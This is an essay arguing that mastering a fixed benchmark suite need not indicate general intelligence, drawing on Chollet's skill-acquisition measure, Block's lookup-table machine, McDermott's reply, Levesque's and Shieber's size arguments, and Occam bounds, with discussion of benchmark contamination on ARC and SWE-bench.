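# Why mastering a fixed benchmark suite need not indicate general intelligence

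## What the argument claims and what would count against it

AI researchers measure progress with benchmarks, which are sets of problems with a rule for scoring the answers. A benchmark suite combines several kinds of problem, and a system that scores well on all of them looks widely capable. People have long disputed whether such a system is also generally intelligent, and chess is the standard example. Chess masters can learn to drive, keep accounts or speak Portuguese, and most have learned many such skills. A chess engine can beat all of them, but it can only play chess.

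The person and the engine acquired their skill in different ways. As the AI researcher François Chollet points out in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), nobody is born knowing chess. Someone who plays it well must have learned it with an ability that also works on many other things. We can't infer such an ability from the play of a machine whose designers built in its chess skill. The team behind Deep Blue, which defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, aimed to build a computer that could beat the best human player, according to IBM's *Deep Blue*. In Chollet's view, the intelligence in such a case belongs to the engineers.

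A *task* is a type of problem with a way of scoring answers, such as playing chess or fixing a software bug. A *fixed suite* is a set of benchmark tasks chosen in advance and known, at least in kind, to the builders of the tested systems. *Mastery* is a score at or near the best attainable, or above that of skilled humans, on every task in the suite. Skill at a task can come from *priors*, the knowledge about the task that a system starts with, or from *experience*, the data or practice it learns from. Chollet objects that developers with unlimited priors or data can "buy" as much skill as they like.

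*Breadth* is the number of different kinds of task that a system does well or that a suite contains. *Transfer* is good performance on tasks unlike those a system's builders designed or trained it for. Deep Blue mastered one task but had almost no breadth or transfer. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) calls the general pattern the "narrow and general dilemma", in which many AI agents excel at specific tasks without matching the range of problems that humans can solve.

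### The premises

1. The builders of AI systems know the tasks of a fixed suite, at least in kind.
2. Builders can solve tasks they know by means that work only on those tasks.
3. So mastery of a fixed suite does not entail general intelligence.

The words "at least in kind" matter in premise 1 because builders seldom need the exact test items to prepare a model for a benchmark. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, publishes puzzles in which the test-taker must work out a rule from a handful of coloured grids, and it keeps the puzzles used for official scoring private. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) nevertheless concludes that frontier models succeeded on its first two puzzle sets partly through a shortcut, which developers may or may not have intended. A model can generate millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and then train on the reasoning. The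 paper's evidence is a run of Google's Gemini 3 in which the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the code that matches integers to colours, yet the model's reasoning used the correct colours. This is good evidence that Gemini 3 had seen the format in training, but it doesn't show how much of the score came from that familiarity.

Premise 1 still applies if the list of tasks is merely made longer. Chollet objects to multi-task suites such as GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, because developers have the whole list and can prepare for everything on it. Intelligence tests for people rest on the assumption that nobody practises for them, but test designers cannot stop AI developers from doing so.

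Premise 2 is more open to attack because "can" could mean possible in principle or feasible in practice. In principle, a builder can make one special-purpose solver per task and add a routine that picks the right one. But each solver takes labour or data to build, so the total required grows with the suite. A defender of broad suites may therefore accept the conclusion in principle but still hold that nobody could gather enough labour or data to build the system it describes.

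The argument concludes only that mastering a fixed benchmark suite does not entail general intelligence, so mastery could still be good evidence of it. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) comes close to the much stronger claim that mastery is no evidence at all. The paper replies to people who take benchmark results as proof that large language models have general capabilities, and it relies on the case of SWE-bench, a test of 2,294 programming problems from the code-hosting site GitHub. It describes an audit in which models from several developers could reproduce some of the reference solutions without any search. This is a strong sign of *contamination*, the presence of test items or close copies in the training data. The paper concludes that the score was "to a material degree" a measure of training configuration and of quirks in the testing software.

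But contamination can explain much of a score, and some of the solutions, without explaining all of them. It makes the score weaker evidence of general intelligence. To establish that the score is no evidence at all, one would have to show that a system without general intelligence was just as likely to reach it as a system with it.

### Two notions of general intelligence

Part of the disagreement is about what mastery would be evidence for. Some writers use "general intelligence" to mean competence at many kinds of task. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) grades generality in this way. Its scale starts with an agent that has mastered a single game but cannot transfer the skill even to closely related games. Higher levels cover a family of similar tasks, then several different domains, then most human cognitive domains, and finally the entire suite of human cognitive tasks. The scale grades performance,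 and the process behind it is secondary. On this definition, a top score on a big enough suite is almost direct evidence of general intelligence, because the suite samples the competence in question. The only worry is about the tasks that the suite left out.

Other writers use "general intelligence" to mean the ability to handle new tasks. *ARC-AGI-3* defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Under this definition, a list of skills already acquired, however long, is at best a sign of general intelligence.

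The best-known definition of intelligence in AI comes from Legg and Hutter's *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), which gathered some 70 definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. These usually treat intelligence as a property of an agent interacting with an environment, and relate it to the agent's success at some goal and how well it adapts to different goals and environments. Legg and Hutter summarize intelligence as measuring "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The definition doesn't mention learning, but they regard it as implicit, since an agent needs to learn in order to succeed so widely.

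That last step holds only if the range includes environments that the agent's builders did not foresee. The whole argument about fixed suites depends on this condition, because an agent might succeed in every environment on a finite list without learning anything if its builders have a copy of the list.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), adds a condition about resources. He describes intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", where optimization means steering the world towards outcomes the agent prefers. MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* (2013) explains "efficient" by comparing two agents that are equally able to get what they want, although one needs far more resources. The agent that needs fewer seems more intelligent, so MIRI measures intelligence as optimization power divided by resources used. Two systems with identical scores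 on a benchmark suite can therefore differ in intelligence. If the builders' preparation counts as a resource, a system that needed months of special engineering for each task would rate poorly on this measure.

No definition along these lines demands success at everything. Chollet notes that people are close to optimal at finding the shortest route through a small set of points, but do worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb at finding the longest. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, conclude that generality is a matter of degree along a huge number of dimensions, with no neutral way to weight them into one scale. They are probably right, which means that any line between "general" and "not general" is partly a choice. The dispute about suites makes most sense if a generally intelligent system is one that does well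 across a wide range of tasks, including tasks that neither the system nor its developers prepared for.

### Degrees of generalization

Situations can also be new to different degrees. Chollet defines generalization as the ability to handle situations that differ from earlier ones, and distinguishes four levels of it.

- No generalization. A program that plays tic-tac-toe by running through every possible continuation faces no uncertainty, so nothing on the board can be new to it or to its author.
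- Local generalization, or robustness. The system handles new cases of a task it knows, given plenty of examples. An image classifier that has trained on many labelled photographs of cats and dogs can sort photographs it has never processed.
- Broad generalization, or flexibility. The system copes with a whole category of related tasks without further human help, including situations that its creators could not have foreseen. Chollet's example is a robot that can enter a random kitchen and make a cup of coffee.
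- Extreme generalization. The system handles entirely new tasks that have only abstract features in common with anything before. In 2019 Chollet's only examples were humans and possibly some other animals.

Mastering a fixed suite requires only local generalization, because even if the items are new, they come from kinds of task the builders anticipated.

Generalization can require that a situation be new to the system alone, or to its developer as well. System-centric generalization is success in situations the system has not met. Machine-learning researchers usually measure this kind, by testing on data held back from training. Developer-aware generalization is success in situations that neither the system nor its developer has met, which in effect treats the developer as part of the system. Evans's ANALOGY, a 1960s program that solved geometric puzzles like those in intelligence tests,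 could show the first kind but not the second. A particular puzzle could be new to the program, but Evans had already worked out how to solve that type of puzzle and written the method down as code, so this is a case where, in Chollet's view, the developer is solving the test.

In these terms, premise 1 is that a fixed suite cannot measure developer-aware generalization. Unlike wide competence, the ability to handle new tasks requires this kind of generalization.

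### How far a top score should move belief

Since mastery may be evidence without being proof, what matters is its strength. Bayes' rule gives it:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(mastery | general) / P(mastery | not general)

The prior odds are the odds, before anyone sees the score, that the system is generally intelligent, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a general system is to master the suite than a system that is not general.

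Invented numbers can illustrate the argument. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of being general, or odds of 1 to 9, and a general system has a 0.9 chance of mastering the suite. If a non-general system has a 0.6 chance, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, so mastery raises the odds to 1.5 to 9 and the probability that the system is general to about 14%. If a non-general system has a 0.03 chance, the ratio is 30, so mastery raises the odds to 30 to 9 and the probability to about 77%. Mastery would be no evidence at all only if a non-general system also had a 0.9 chance, the same as a general one.

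So the dispute is over P(mastery | not general). In chess, this probability is close to zero for humans, because hardly any could reach master strength without a general ability to learn, but close to one for machines built to play chess. Chilson and Schwitzgebel make a similar point about IQ tests, on which language models can beat the human average. They argue that the scores at best correlate with wider abilities in humans, and that the correlation need not hold for anything else. They also argue that one bizarre mistake is weak evidence against general intelligence, because every kind of mind has blind spots.

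Adding tasks to a suite lowers the chance that a non-general system will pass all of them, but how much depends on whether the shortcuts it uses are independent. If it has a 0.6 chance of passing each of ten tasks and the results are independent, its chance of passing all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.006. But if its builders know the tasks in advance and prepare for all of them, the results are correlated, and the chance of passing all ten may stay near 0.6.

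Only a demonstration that no non-general system could master the suite would count against the conclusion itself. To count against the habit of using that conclusion to dismiss scores, it would be enough to show that systems which master a suite also do well at tasks devised later, or that shortcuts for a suite that broad require more resources than anyone has. Scores that collapse after small changes to the tasks would support the argument.

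Test designers can also try to reduce the chance by keeping the tasks new. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games without instructions, in which the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. The designers wanted every game to differ from existing video games and from the others in the set. They judged two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. In March 2026, frontier models scored below 1% on games that people could solve completely. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September the model scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own notes and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. The higher score brought the benchmark close to saturation, the point where top scores no longer separate the best systems. The model needed fewer actions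 than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

This is much better evidence of general intelligence than a win at chess. How much better depends on how different the private games are from anything OpenAI could have trained on, since the format had been public for months. If practice on generated look-alikes is enough for mastery, as the foundation believes it was for the earlier puzzles, the probability that a system without general intelligence would master the games is still high. That probability is low if the games are as different from one another as the designers intended.

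## Thought experiments and constructions: solving known tasks without general ability

Describing one system that masters a benchmark suite but lacks general intelligence is enough to prove that mastery doesn't entail general intelligence. Suppose builders already have a separate program for each task in the suite. They can combine these into a single program, a *dispatcher*, that identifies the task from a label or the input's format and then runs the stored solution.

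If the stored solutions are perfect and the dispatcher always identifies the task correctly, it gets a perfect score. Its length is about the sum of its parts:

length of dispatcher ≈ length of solution 1 + … + length of solution n + length of recogniser

Solutions to 57 tasks, at 10 kilobytes each, take up 570 kilobytes. Picking one of the 57 tasks takes only 6 bits, since 6 bits can label 64 things, although the code that extracts those bits from the input might need a few more kilobytes. The whole program would be smaller than a typical phone photograph, and a 58th task would add another 10 kilobytes.

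The recipe doesn't specify what the dispatcher does with a task that is not on the list. It might stop with an error message, or run the solution to task 12 and produce nonsense. The builders could also add a final line that hands any unfamiliar task to a system capable of learning it. The program would get the same score on the suite with or without that line, because none of the listed tasks would reach it. So no scoring rule for these 57 tasks could distinguish a general system from a narrow one in every case. The narrow version would count as general only if general intelligence were defined as competence at the listed tasks.

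The parts of a dispatcher are ordinary engineered systems. *AI Evaluation* (2014) observes that AI systems usually include a great deal of programming and knowledge specific to their task, and that many of the most successful ones solve it differently from people. But building a dispatcher requires a solution for every task. If the only known solution to one of them is itself a generally intelligent system, the dispatcher contains that system and is no longer a counterexample. Chollet allows for such a case, holding that skill at a task never demonstrates intelligence unless the task is a "meta-task" of acquiring skills across a broad range of other tasks.

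### A machine that stores conversations

The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that even perfect performance on the Turing test would not be enough to show that a machine is intelligent. In the test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. Block uses "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason, not what makes one person cleverer than another.

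Block first strengthens the view he wants to refute by removing its reliance on human judges, who are too easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum's program of about two hundred lines imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words, and his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. Block instead considers the claim that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks.

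Block's counterexample starts from all the strings of sentences that somebody could type in an hour. This set is finite because English has a finite number of words. A large team of programmers keeps every string that reads as a conversation in which one party makes sense. To keep the replies consistent, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The machine stores these strings. When the judge types sentence A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge answers with C, it finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them. A version that needs less storage uses a branching tree with one reply to each possible remark.

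This machine would respond sensibly to anything for an hour, but Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence in its answers belongs to the programmers. If it makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of it. He infers what he calls psychologism, the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could behave identically in every possible situation even though only one was intelligent.

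The idea of such a table predates Block's paper. The AI pioneer John McCarthy mentioned it in passing in 1956, according to McDermott's *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013). In the same year, McCarthy and Claude Shannon argued that a definition of thinking has to take account of how a machine arrives at its responses.

Block holds that a programmed machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, much as children do even though their parents produced them. This answers the objection that his reasoning would deny intelligence to every machine, since people program them all. His machine differs because its processing is so elementary. He adds that the same table would be just as unintelligent if it had come into existence by cosmic accident, without any programmers.

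*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) points out that the table would also be much too large to fit inside the observable universe. Block replies that he is attacking a claim about the concept of intelligence, so his machine only has to be logically possible. That is fair, but a machine that nobody could build is no evidence about how often unintelligent systems pass tests in practice. Posting on an online forum as NedBlock (2010), he later stated the conclusion in suitably narrow terms, writing that passing a Turing Test of finite length "does not entail actual intelligence". The same conclusion applies to a fixed suite, where a list of tasks replaces the hour of conversation.

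### Buying skill with knowledge or data

Chollet's version of the argument needs no impossible machine. He describes two ways in which developers can buy skill, and they use both.

Developers can put prior knowledge into the system. An engineer can write a chatbot by specifying an answer to each query, or code the solution to one kind of puzzle, as Evans did in ANALOGY. The dispatcher gets all its skill this way.

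Developers can also supply training data. Chollet's example is a hashtable, a data structure that stores pairs of keys and values and quickly finds the value for a given key. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) likens Block's machine to a lookup in such a table. An ordinary hashtable requires an exact match, but Chollet's uses a function that groups similar inputs, so a new input retrieves the response stored for its nearest neighbour. To make the table master a video game, a developer would collect a dense sample of the game's possible situations and store a good action with each. During play, the table would find the stored situation most like the current one and output its action.

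This table learns from data, and it can handle new situations if they are close enough to stored ones. The matching function determines how close they must be, and adding data doesn't change that. More data can therefore take the table from hopeless to superhuman at a game without changing its ability to generalize. Chollet concludes that it could "solve" any task for which developers can generate unlimited training data, including any video game.

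Chollet's argument depends largely on training data being unlimited. A game simulator can easily generate new situations, but driving data has to be collected on real roads. Chollet cites a finding that 30 million training situations were too few for a deep-learning model to learn to drive by simply imitating labelled examples. So his argument is strongest for suites of simulated tasks and weaker for tasks whose data come slowly from the world.

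In 2019 Chollet thought the deep-learning models of the day were similar in concept to his hashtable, but allowed that later models might generalize more strongly. The comparison is now mainly of historical interest, because it is hard to apply to a model like GPT-6 Astra, which can work out the rules of an interactive game while playing it. His argument about what benchmark scores can show doesn't depend on the comparison.

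In both ways of obtaining skill, Chollet sees a confusion between a process and the artifact it produces. Evans's intelligence would also have worked on countless other problems, but his program ANALOGY held only one result of it. Chollet considers such code no more intelligent than the ink and paper of a written proof. He applies the same distinction to machine learning. A training algorithm that can produce players for many games may be intelligent, but the finished network that plays one of them is the output of that process, which he calls a "skill program".

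Block judges intelligence by how a system produces its responses when it answers, while Chollet judges it by how the system acquired its skill. A program that reasoned at length about chess positions but could never learn anything else might meet Block's criterion but would not meet Chollet's. Recent language models blur Chollet's distinction between the process of acquiring skill and the artifact that process produces, because a trained network is an artifact that can still pick up a new skill from the examples in a prompt.

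### Measuring what a system adds to its preparation

If developers can raise a system's skill by giving it more built-in knowledge or training, a measure of intelligence has to account for those inputs. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns its priors and experience into new skill over some range of tasks. He makes this definition precise by measuring priors and experience in bits.

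Let S be the shortest program that performs a task to the required standard, and let H(S) be its length in bits. H(S | X) is the length of the shortest program that produces S given X, so it measures how much of the solution X leaves out. The three quantities below are each expressed as a fraction of H(S).

- Priors = [H(S) − H(S | starting state)] / H(S). This is the share of the solution that the system contains before training.
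- Experience is the relevant information that the training data add at each step and the system did not already have, summed over all steps and divided by H(S).
- Generalization difficulty = H(S | training solution, starting state) / H(S). The training solution is the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training situations. This fraction is the share of S that neither it nor the starting state supplies.

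Chollet illustrates generalization difficulty with two labelled training points on a line, −0.75 (False) and 0.15 (True). One of the shortest programs that fits both labels a number True if it is above zero. This program fails on the test point, −0.1, whose label is True. A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. Generalization difficulty is above zero here because passing the test requires information that the simplest solution to the training data leaves out. It would be zero if that solution also passed the test.

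Leaving the starting state out of the formula gives system-centric difficulty, and including it makes the measure developer-aware. The contribution of each task to the system's intelligence is then roughly

skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

Chollet weights this by how much people value the task and averages it over all tasks in the chosen range. He also weights it by the probability of the training histories that lead to the required skill, so a system that succeeds only some of the time gets less credit.

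Suppose a task's shortest solution is 1,000 bits long, and a system's starting state already supplies 950 of them. The system's priors are then 950/1,000 = 0.95. The training solution may supply some of the 50 missing bits, so the developer-aware generalization difficulty is at most 50/1,000 = 0.05. If training data supply all 50, experience is 0.05, and the fraction in the formula is at most 0.05/(0.95 + 0.05) = 0.05.

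A second system starts with 100 of the 1,000 bits and gets the other 900 from its training data, so its priors are 0.1 and its experience is 0.9. Suppose the simplest program for the training situations discards much of that information, so that the program and the starting state together still lack 400 bits of the solution. The generalization difficulty is then 0.4, and the fraction is 0.4/(0.1 + 0.9) = 0.4. Both systems end with the same skill, but the second gets at least eight times as much credit for it.

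The dispatcher does far worse than either. Assume that each of its 10-kilobyte (80,000-bit) solutions is the shortest possible. Given the dispatcher, it takes only about 6 more bits to specify which of the 57 solutions to copy out. The generalization difficulty of each task is therefore at most about 6/80,000, or less than 0.01%.

But a very intelligent system that happened to start with all 57 solutions would get the same low figure, so the figure doesn't show that a well-prepared system is unintelligent. The formula gives almost no credit for tasks the system was already fully prepared to solve, and a range made up only of such tasks can't distinguish an intelligent system from an unintelligent one.

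Nobody can apply the formula directly, because no program can compute H for every input. Chollet accepts that fully quantifying prior knowledge is impractical and recommends comparing only systems that start with similar priors. Such a comparison is hard to arrange between a person and a model trained on a large part of the internet.

Chollet's definition of intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency is also open to dispute. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, one speaker doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to this efficiency, but accepts that it is a manifestation of intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that, in going from definition to benchmark, Chollet's approach ties intelligence so closely to one class of abstraction puzzle that it risks measuring aptitude for those puzzles.

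Both doubts are reasonable, and Chollet doesn't present his definition as the only correct one. But even if both are correct, mastering the listed tasks doesn't imply general intelligence. The dispatcher is a counterexample under any definition that requires success beyond the list, whether or not the definition mentions efficiency.

### Could a table be intelligent after all?

McDermott, a computer scientist, disputes the assumption, made by most readers of Block's paper, that a system that only looks up its answers can't be intelligent. He suggests that the lookup table might be an optimized version of an intelligent program.

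McDermott first rules out Block's account of where the table comes from. If an actor plays Aunt Bertha and answers the judge live, the judge is plainly talking to a person. The actor could be replaced by a crowd of actors who record a reply to each possible next remark just before the judge makes it, then by a larger crowd who stay two remarks ahead, and so on until the actors have recorded the whole conversation tree in advance. McDermott argues that the judge is communicating with the actors in every case, so a table made this way only transmits the actors' replies after a delay and shouldn't be eligible for the test.

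He then offers another origin. Assume that a computer program could model a human mind, leaving aside whether it would have conscious experience. A program that models Aunt Bertha would run in a loop. It would read a remark, consult and update its store of beliefs, type a reply and start again. McDermott proves that a series of mechanical rewritings can turn this loop into the table:

1. Add a countdown, so that the loop has to end after an hour.
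2. At the point where the program reads the first remark, write a separate branch for every remark that the judge could type.
3. Within each branch the remark is known, so run the program's reasoning in advance and replace it with an instruction to type the finished reply.
4. Do the same for the second remark within every branch, then the third, until the hour has run out.

Compilers, which translate code into a form a computer can run, use milder versions of these steps to make software faster. At first, the program's store of beliefs includes the belief that Aunt Bertha's husband is called Herb. By the end, that belief remains only as the reply "Herb" in each branch where the judge asks for his name, and the program no longer needs the store. Since no step changes the program's behaviour, McDermott asks at which step it stops being intelligent. He finds no plausible candidate and concludes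 that if the original program had mental states, the table does too.

McDermott's story is a good reply to the charge that every answer in the table repeats a programmer's thought, because nobody in the story thought of the answers. It is less convincing as proof that the table thinks, because the program could lose its intelligence gradually, with no single step removing it, as a man goes bald one hair at a time. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) proposes a graded measure that allows for such a gradual loss. A table with m entries of b bits each scores log₂ m / (m × b), so a table of 1,000 entries with 100 bits each scores about 10/100,000, or 0.0001, and larger tables score even lower. On such a measure, the program's intelligence would fall as McDermott's rewriting multiplied its branches, although its conversation stayed the same. He could answer that size has nothing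 to do with thought. The rewriting argument doesn't settle this disagreement over whether intelligence depends on which answers a system would give or on how it gets to them.

### The same reply applied to a short list of tasks

McDermott's argument requires that the table be exhaustive, that its makers know every possible input, and that its working life have a fixed limit. Within its hour, an exhaustive conversation table can respond sensibly to any typed task the judge invents, including tasks nobody has set before. No benchmark suite requires this ability. If the table lacks general intelligence, the reason must lie in its processing or its history, because its behaviour has no gaps.

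A lookup table can get full marks on a benchmark without being able to answer any other question. If a test has 1,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each, always in the same order, each answer takes 2 bits to store. The complete table is then 2,000 bits long, or 250 bytes, and anyone with the answer key can type it in.

If someone instead made this table in McDermott's way, by rewriting a brilliant program for those 1,000 questions only, the result would be the same 250 bytes. Whatever one decides about Aunt Bertha, this table would have no more ability on other questions than the copy of the answer key, because the rewriting would have discarded everything not needed for the 1,000 answers.

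McDermott himself comes close to conceding this point. He imagines tables that perform one amazing feat, such as settling any mathematical conjecture short enough to type, and says that most of them would not have psychological states. He defends only tables that can pass for a human being across a whole conversation. His reply may save the inference from passing an unrestricted Turing Test to being intelligent, but it can't save the inference from answering a finite list of known questions.

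Keeping the exact questions secret would make such a small table useless, but builders who know what kinds of questions to expect can still use the dispatcher, which stores a method for each kind.

### From possible systems to likely ones

The constructions prove that a system without general intelligence can master a fixed suite. They don't show how likely such a system is to do so, which is the term P(mastery | not general) in Bayes' rule. A 580-kilobyte dispatcher is easy to describe, but to build one, someone has to choose to do so and have the 57 solutions to put in it.

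Competition can encourage this kind of narrow success, because developers rewarded only for a score have no reason to develop abilities that the score doesn't measure. Chollet mentions Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, where the winning models are often too specialized for the contest to use on the real problem behind it. This is a milder fault than having no ability beyond the test items, but the same incentive can lead to both.

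Deliberate dispatchers are also easy to expose, since anyone who reads the code will find a list of tasks. Trained networks are harder to judge because nobody wrote down their methods. *Representation in large language models* (2025) takes seriously the question of whether language models work like lookup tables, and notes that describing the task a model solves does not establish which algorithm it uses. The paper gives the comparison of a multiplication table up to 12 × 12. On any test within that range, the table does as well as someone who can multiply, but it has no entry for 13 × 12.

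Training can produce a system that memorizes answers or one that computes them, and sometimes it produces first one and then the other. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes a 2023 experiment in which a model learned modular addition, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. The model first memorized its training examples, then developed a general algorithm with more training, and finally shed the memorized material. This is evidence against assuming that a trained network with a high score must be a lookup table, although the algorithm was general only for modular addition. A test would have to include sums left out of the training data to distinguish the memorizing model from the later one, because both could answer the training examples.

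## Mathematical replies: when breadth rules out shortcuts

A lookup table has to grow with the number of questions it answers, whereas a program that works out the answers can stay the same size. Several writers use this difference to defend tests of behaviour. They accept that a table could pass a narrow test, but argue that the table for a broad enough test would not fit in any machine, so anything that passes such a test must be working out the answers.

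### Adding twenty numbers

The computer scientist Hector Levesque argues this with arithmetic in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009). He imagines a person who can't add, alone in a room with a book of instructions. People outside pass in lists of twenty ten-digit numbers, and the person has to hand back the sum of each list.

The book could be a table with ten billion chapters, one for each possible first number. Each chapter would have ten billion sections for the second number, and so on for twenty levels, with the sum printed at the end of every path. Someone using this book would always be right without adding anything. But the book would need (10¹⁰)²⁰ = 10²⁰⁰ entries, and Levesque puts the number of atoms in the universe at about 10¹⁰⁰, so every atom would have to store 10¹⁰⁰ sums. A partial table wouldn't help. Levesque took 10²⁰ entries to be the limit of storage technology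 at the time, and a table of that size would have a 10⁻¹⁸⁰ chance of containing a randomly chosen list.

A different book could be as short as a pamphlet, with a 10 × 10 table of single-digit sums and instructions for working through the columns from right to left and carrying. Levesque holds that anyone who memorizes the pamphlet has learned to add, even if they have never heard of addition. One more page would extend the method to lists of any length, which no fixed table can handle.

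Levesque's conclusion depends on the size of the problem. A table of the sums of two ten-digit numbers would have only 10²⁰ entries, so a machine just might be able to look them up, and its correct answers wouldn't show that it could add.

Levesque is replying to the philosopher John Searle, who imagined a man answering messages in Chinese by following a book, without understanding any Chinese. Levesque argues that if nobody can fake a twenty-number sum, nobody should expect to fake an unrestricted conversation. This step is less secure than the arithmetic because we know what a compact method for addition looks like but, as Levesque admits, can describe the book for Chinese only vaguely.

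A pocket calculator would pass his test, which is a further difficulty for benchmark suites. A huge range of inputs forces a machine to have a method, but that method may work for only one task. A dispatcher contains one such method per task, so the size of the universe does not rule it out. To exclude dispatchers, a suite would need more kinds of task than builders could write or train methods for.

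### How long a memorized conversation could last

In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber applies similar reasoning to Block's table of conversations. He estimates how much information the universe could hold, assuming one bit in every cube with sides of 10⁻³⁵ metres, the scale below which storing anything would create a black hole. This gives about 10¹⁸⁴ bits, which he rounds up to 10²⁰⁰. English text carries roughly one bit per character, so each character the judge types doubles the number of conversations the table has to cover. The table no longer fits in the universe after about 670 characters, or 140 words, which take under a minute to say at a natural pace.

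The sequel, Shieber's *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), also accounts for the time the machine needs to fetch its replies, since no signal travels faster than light. If the store is too wide, replies from its far side arrive too late. In Shieber's calculations, this cuts the longest possible test to about 27 seconds. A store one mile in radius, holding a terabit in each cubic centimetre, would run out of replies after 5.6 seconds.

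These figures hardly depend on the physical assumptions, because each additional second of conversation multiplies the required storage by about 100,000 at the speaking rate Shieber assumes. He finds that if the universe were ten times older, his estimate without the signal delay would rise only from 36.6 to 37.2 seconds.

Shieber grants that Block's machine is logically possible. He wants a weaker proof, one that could fail only if the physics were badly wrong or the judge were extremely unlucky. That may be all Turing needed. McDermott reports a similar argument from the philosophers Copeland and Proudfoot, who hold that Turing was making a claim about the actual world rather than defining the word "think".

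A table could pass by luck because a judge asks only a few of the questions it would have to cover. Shieber compares this to throwing darts at random at a board that is partly red. If most of a large number of darts hit red, most of the board is probably red. Suppose a program can hold a sensible conversation on fewer than half of all possible openings. Its chance of doing so on 75% of k randomly chosen ones is at most e^(−k/16), which is about 1 in 500 for k = 100 and about 1 in 10²⁷ for k = 1,000.

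The dartboard argument requires random questions that the program's builders don't know in advance. Otherwise, Shieber says, the result is a "cooked demo", in which the questioner stays on topics the program can handle and the transcript looks as convincing as one from a real test. He also notes that storing replies to a known sample of questions takes space only in proportion to the sample's length, so his argument doesn't extend to a published list of questions.

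Even with random questions, the storage limit applies only to machines that keep a separate entry for every conversation. A table that groups similar remarks, like Chollet's modified hashtable, could be far smaller. Shieber claims only to have defeated Block's counterexample and leaves open whether some other argument shows that an unintelligent machine could pass.

### Compactness as an extra requirement

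The physical limits do not rule out a small table. According to McDermott, Dowe and Hajek (1997) proposed in *A computational extension to the Turing Test* that a program should have to be of reasonable size as well as pass the test, which it could do only by compressing its information about the world. If a test has 10,000 questions with four options each, the answer key takes 20,000 bits. A limit of 5,000 bits would exclude the key but allow a short program that works out the answers.

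In notes on his publications page, Dowe explains that he and Hájek proposed compression as a measure of one part of intelligence, inductive learning, which is the ability to find general patterns in particular cases. To find a shorter description of some data, a program has to exploit a pattern in them. Shieber tries to infer compactness from behaviour and physics, but Dowe and Hájek's examiners have to look inside the machine and measure it. Requiring this inspection amounts to conceding Block's point that behaviour alone isn't enough.

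### The Occam bound

A limit on program size also allows a guarantee about new tasks. Learning theorists call it an Occam bound, after Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations. Suppose testers draw m tasks independently from a wider population, and a program L bits long solves all of them. We want to know how often it could fail on other tasks from the same population.

1. Consider any program that fails on more than a fraction ε of the population. Its chance of solving one randomly drawn task is below 1 − ε, so its chance of solving all m is below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm).
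2. Only 2^L different programs are L bits long. The chance that at least one of the bad ones solves all m tasks is therefore at most 2^L × e^(−εm).
3. Let δ be the risk we will accept that the sample misleads us. Setting 2^L × e^(−εm) equal to δ and solving for ε gives the bound.

So, with probability at least 1 − δ,

failure rate on new tasks ≤ (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

For δ = 0.05 and a program of 1,000 bits, the numerator is 693 + 3 = 696. If the program has solved 57 tasks, the bound is 696/57, or about 12. No failure rate can exceed 1, so this bound is uninformative. If it has solved 10,000 tasks, the bound is about 0.07, and the program will fail on at most about 7% of new tasks.

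The bound holds even if the builders have studied all m tasks and picked the program that fits them best, because step 2 covers all 2^L programs. Any preparation they put into the program has to fit in its L bits.

A stored list of answers cannot benefit from this. If each answer takes b bits, then L = mb, and the bound becomes b × 0.69 + ln(1/δ)/m. Adding tasks shrinks only the second term. If b is 2 or more, the bound stays above 1. For true-or-false questions, where b is 1, it falls towards 0.69, which is worse than the 0.5 failure rate expected from tossing a coin.

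The most precise form of the reply to the argument about fixed suites is that a program much shorter than the list of answers it produces can't have stored them separately, so it must exploit something the tasks have in common. If the tasks are a random sample, other tasks in the population very probably share it.

The program doesn't need a perfect score. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, use a version for systems that make some mistakes:

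failure rate on new tasks ≤ failure rate on the sample + √[(L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m]

A 1,000-bit program that failed on 10% of 10,000 sampled tasks would fail on at most 10% + 19% = 29% of new ones.

### What the bound assumes

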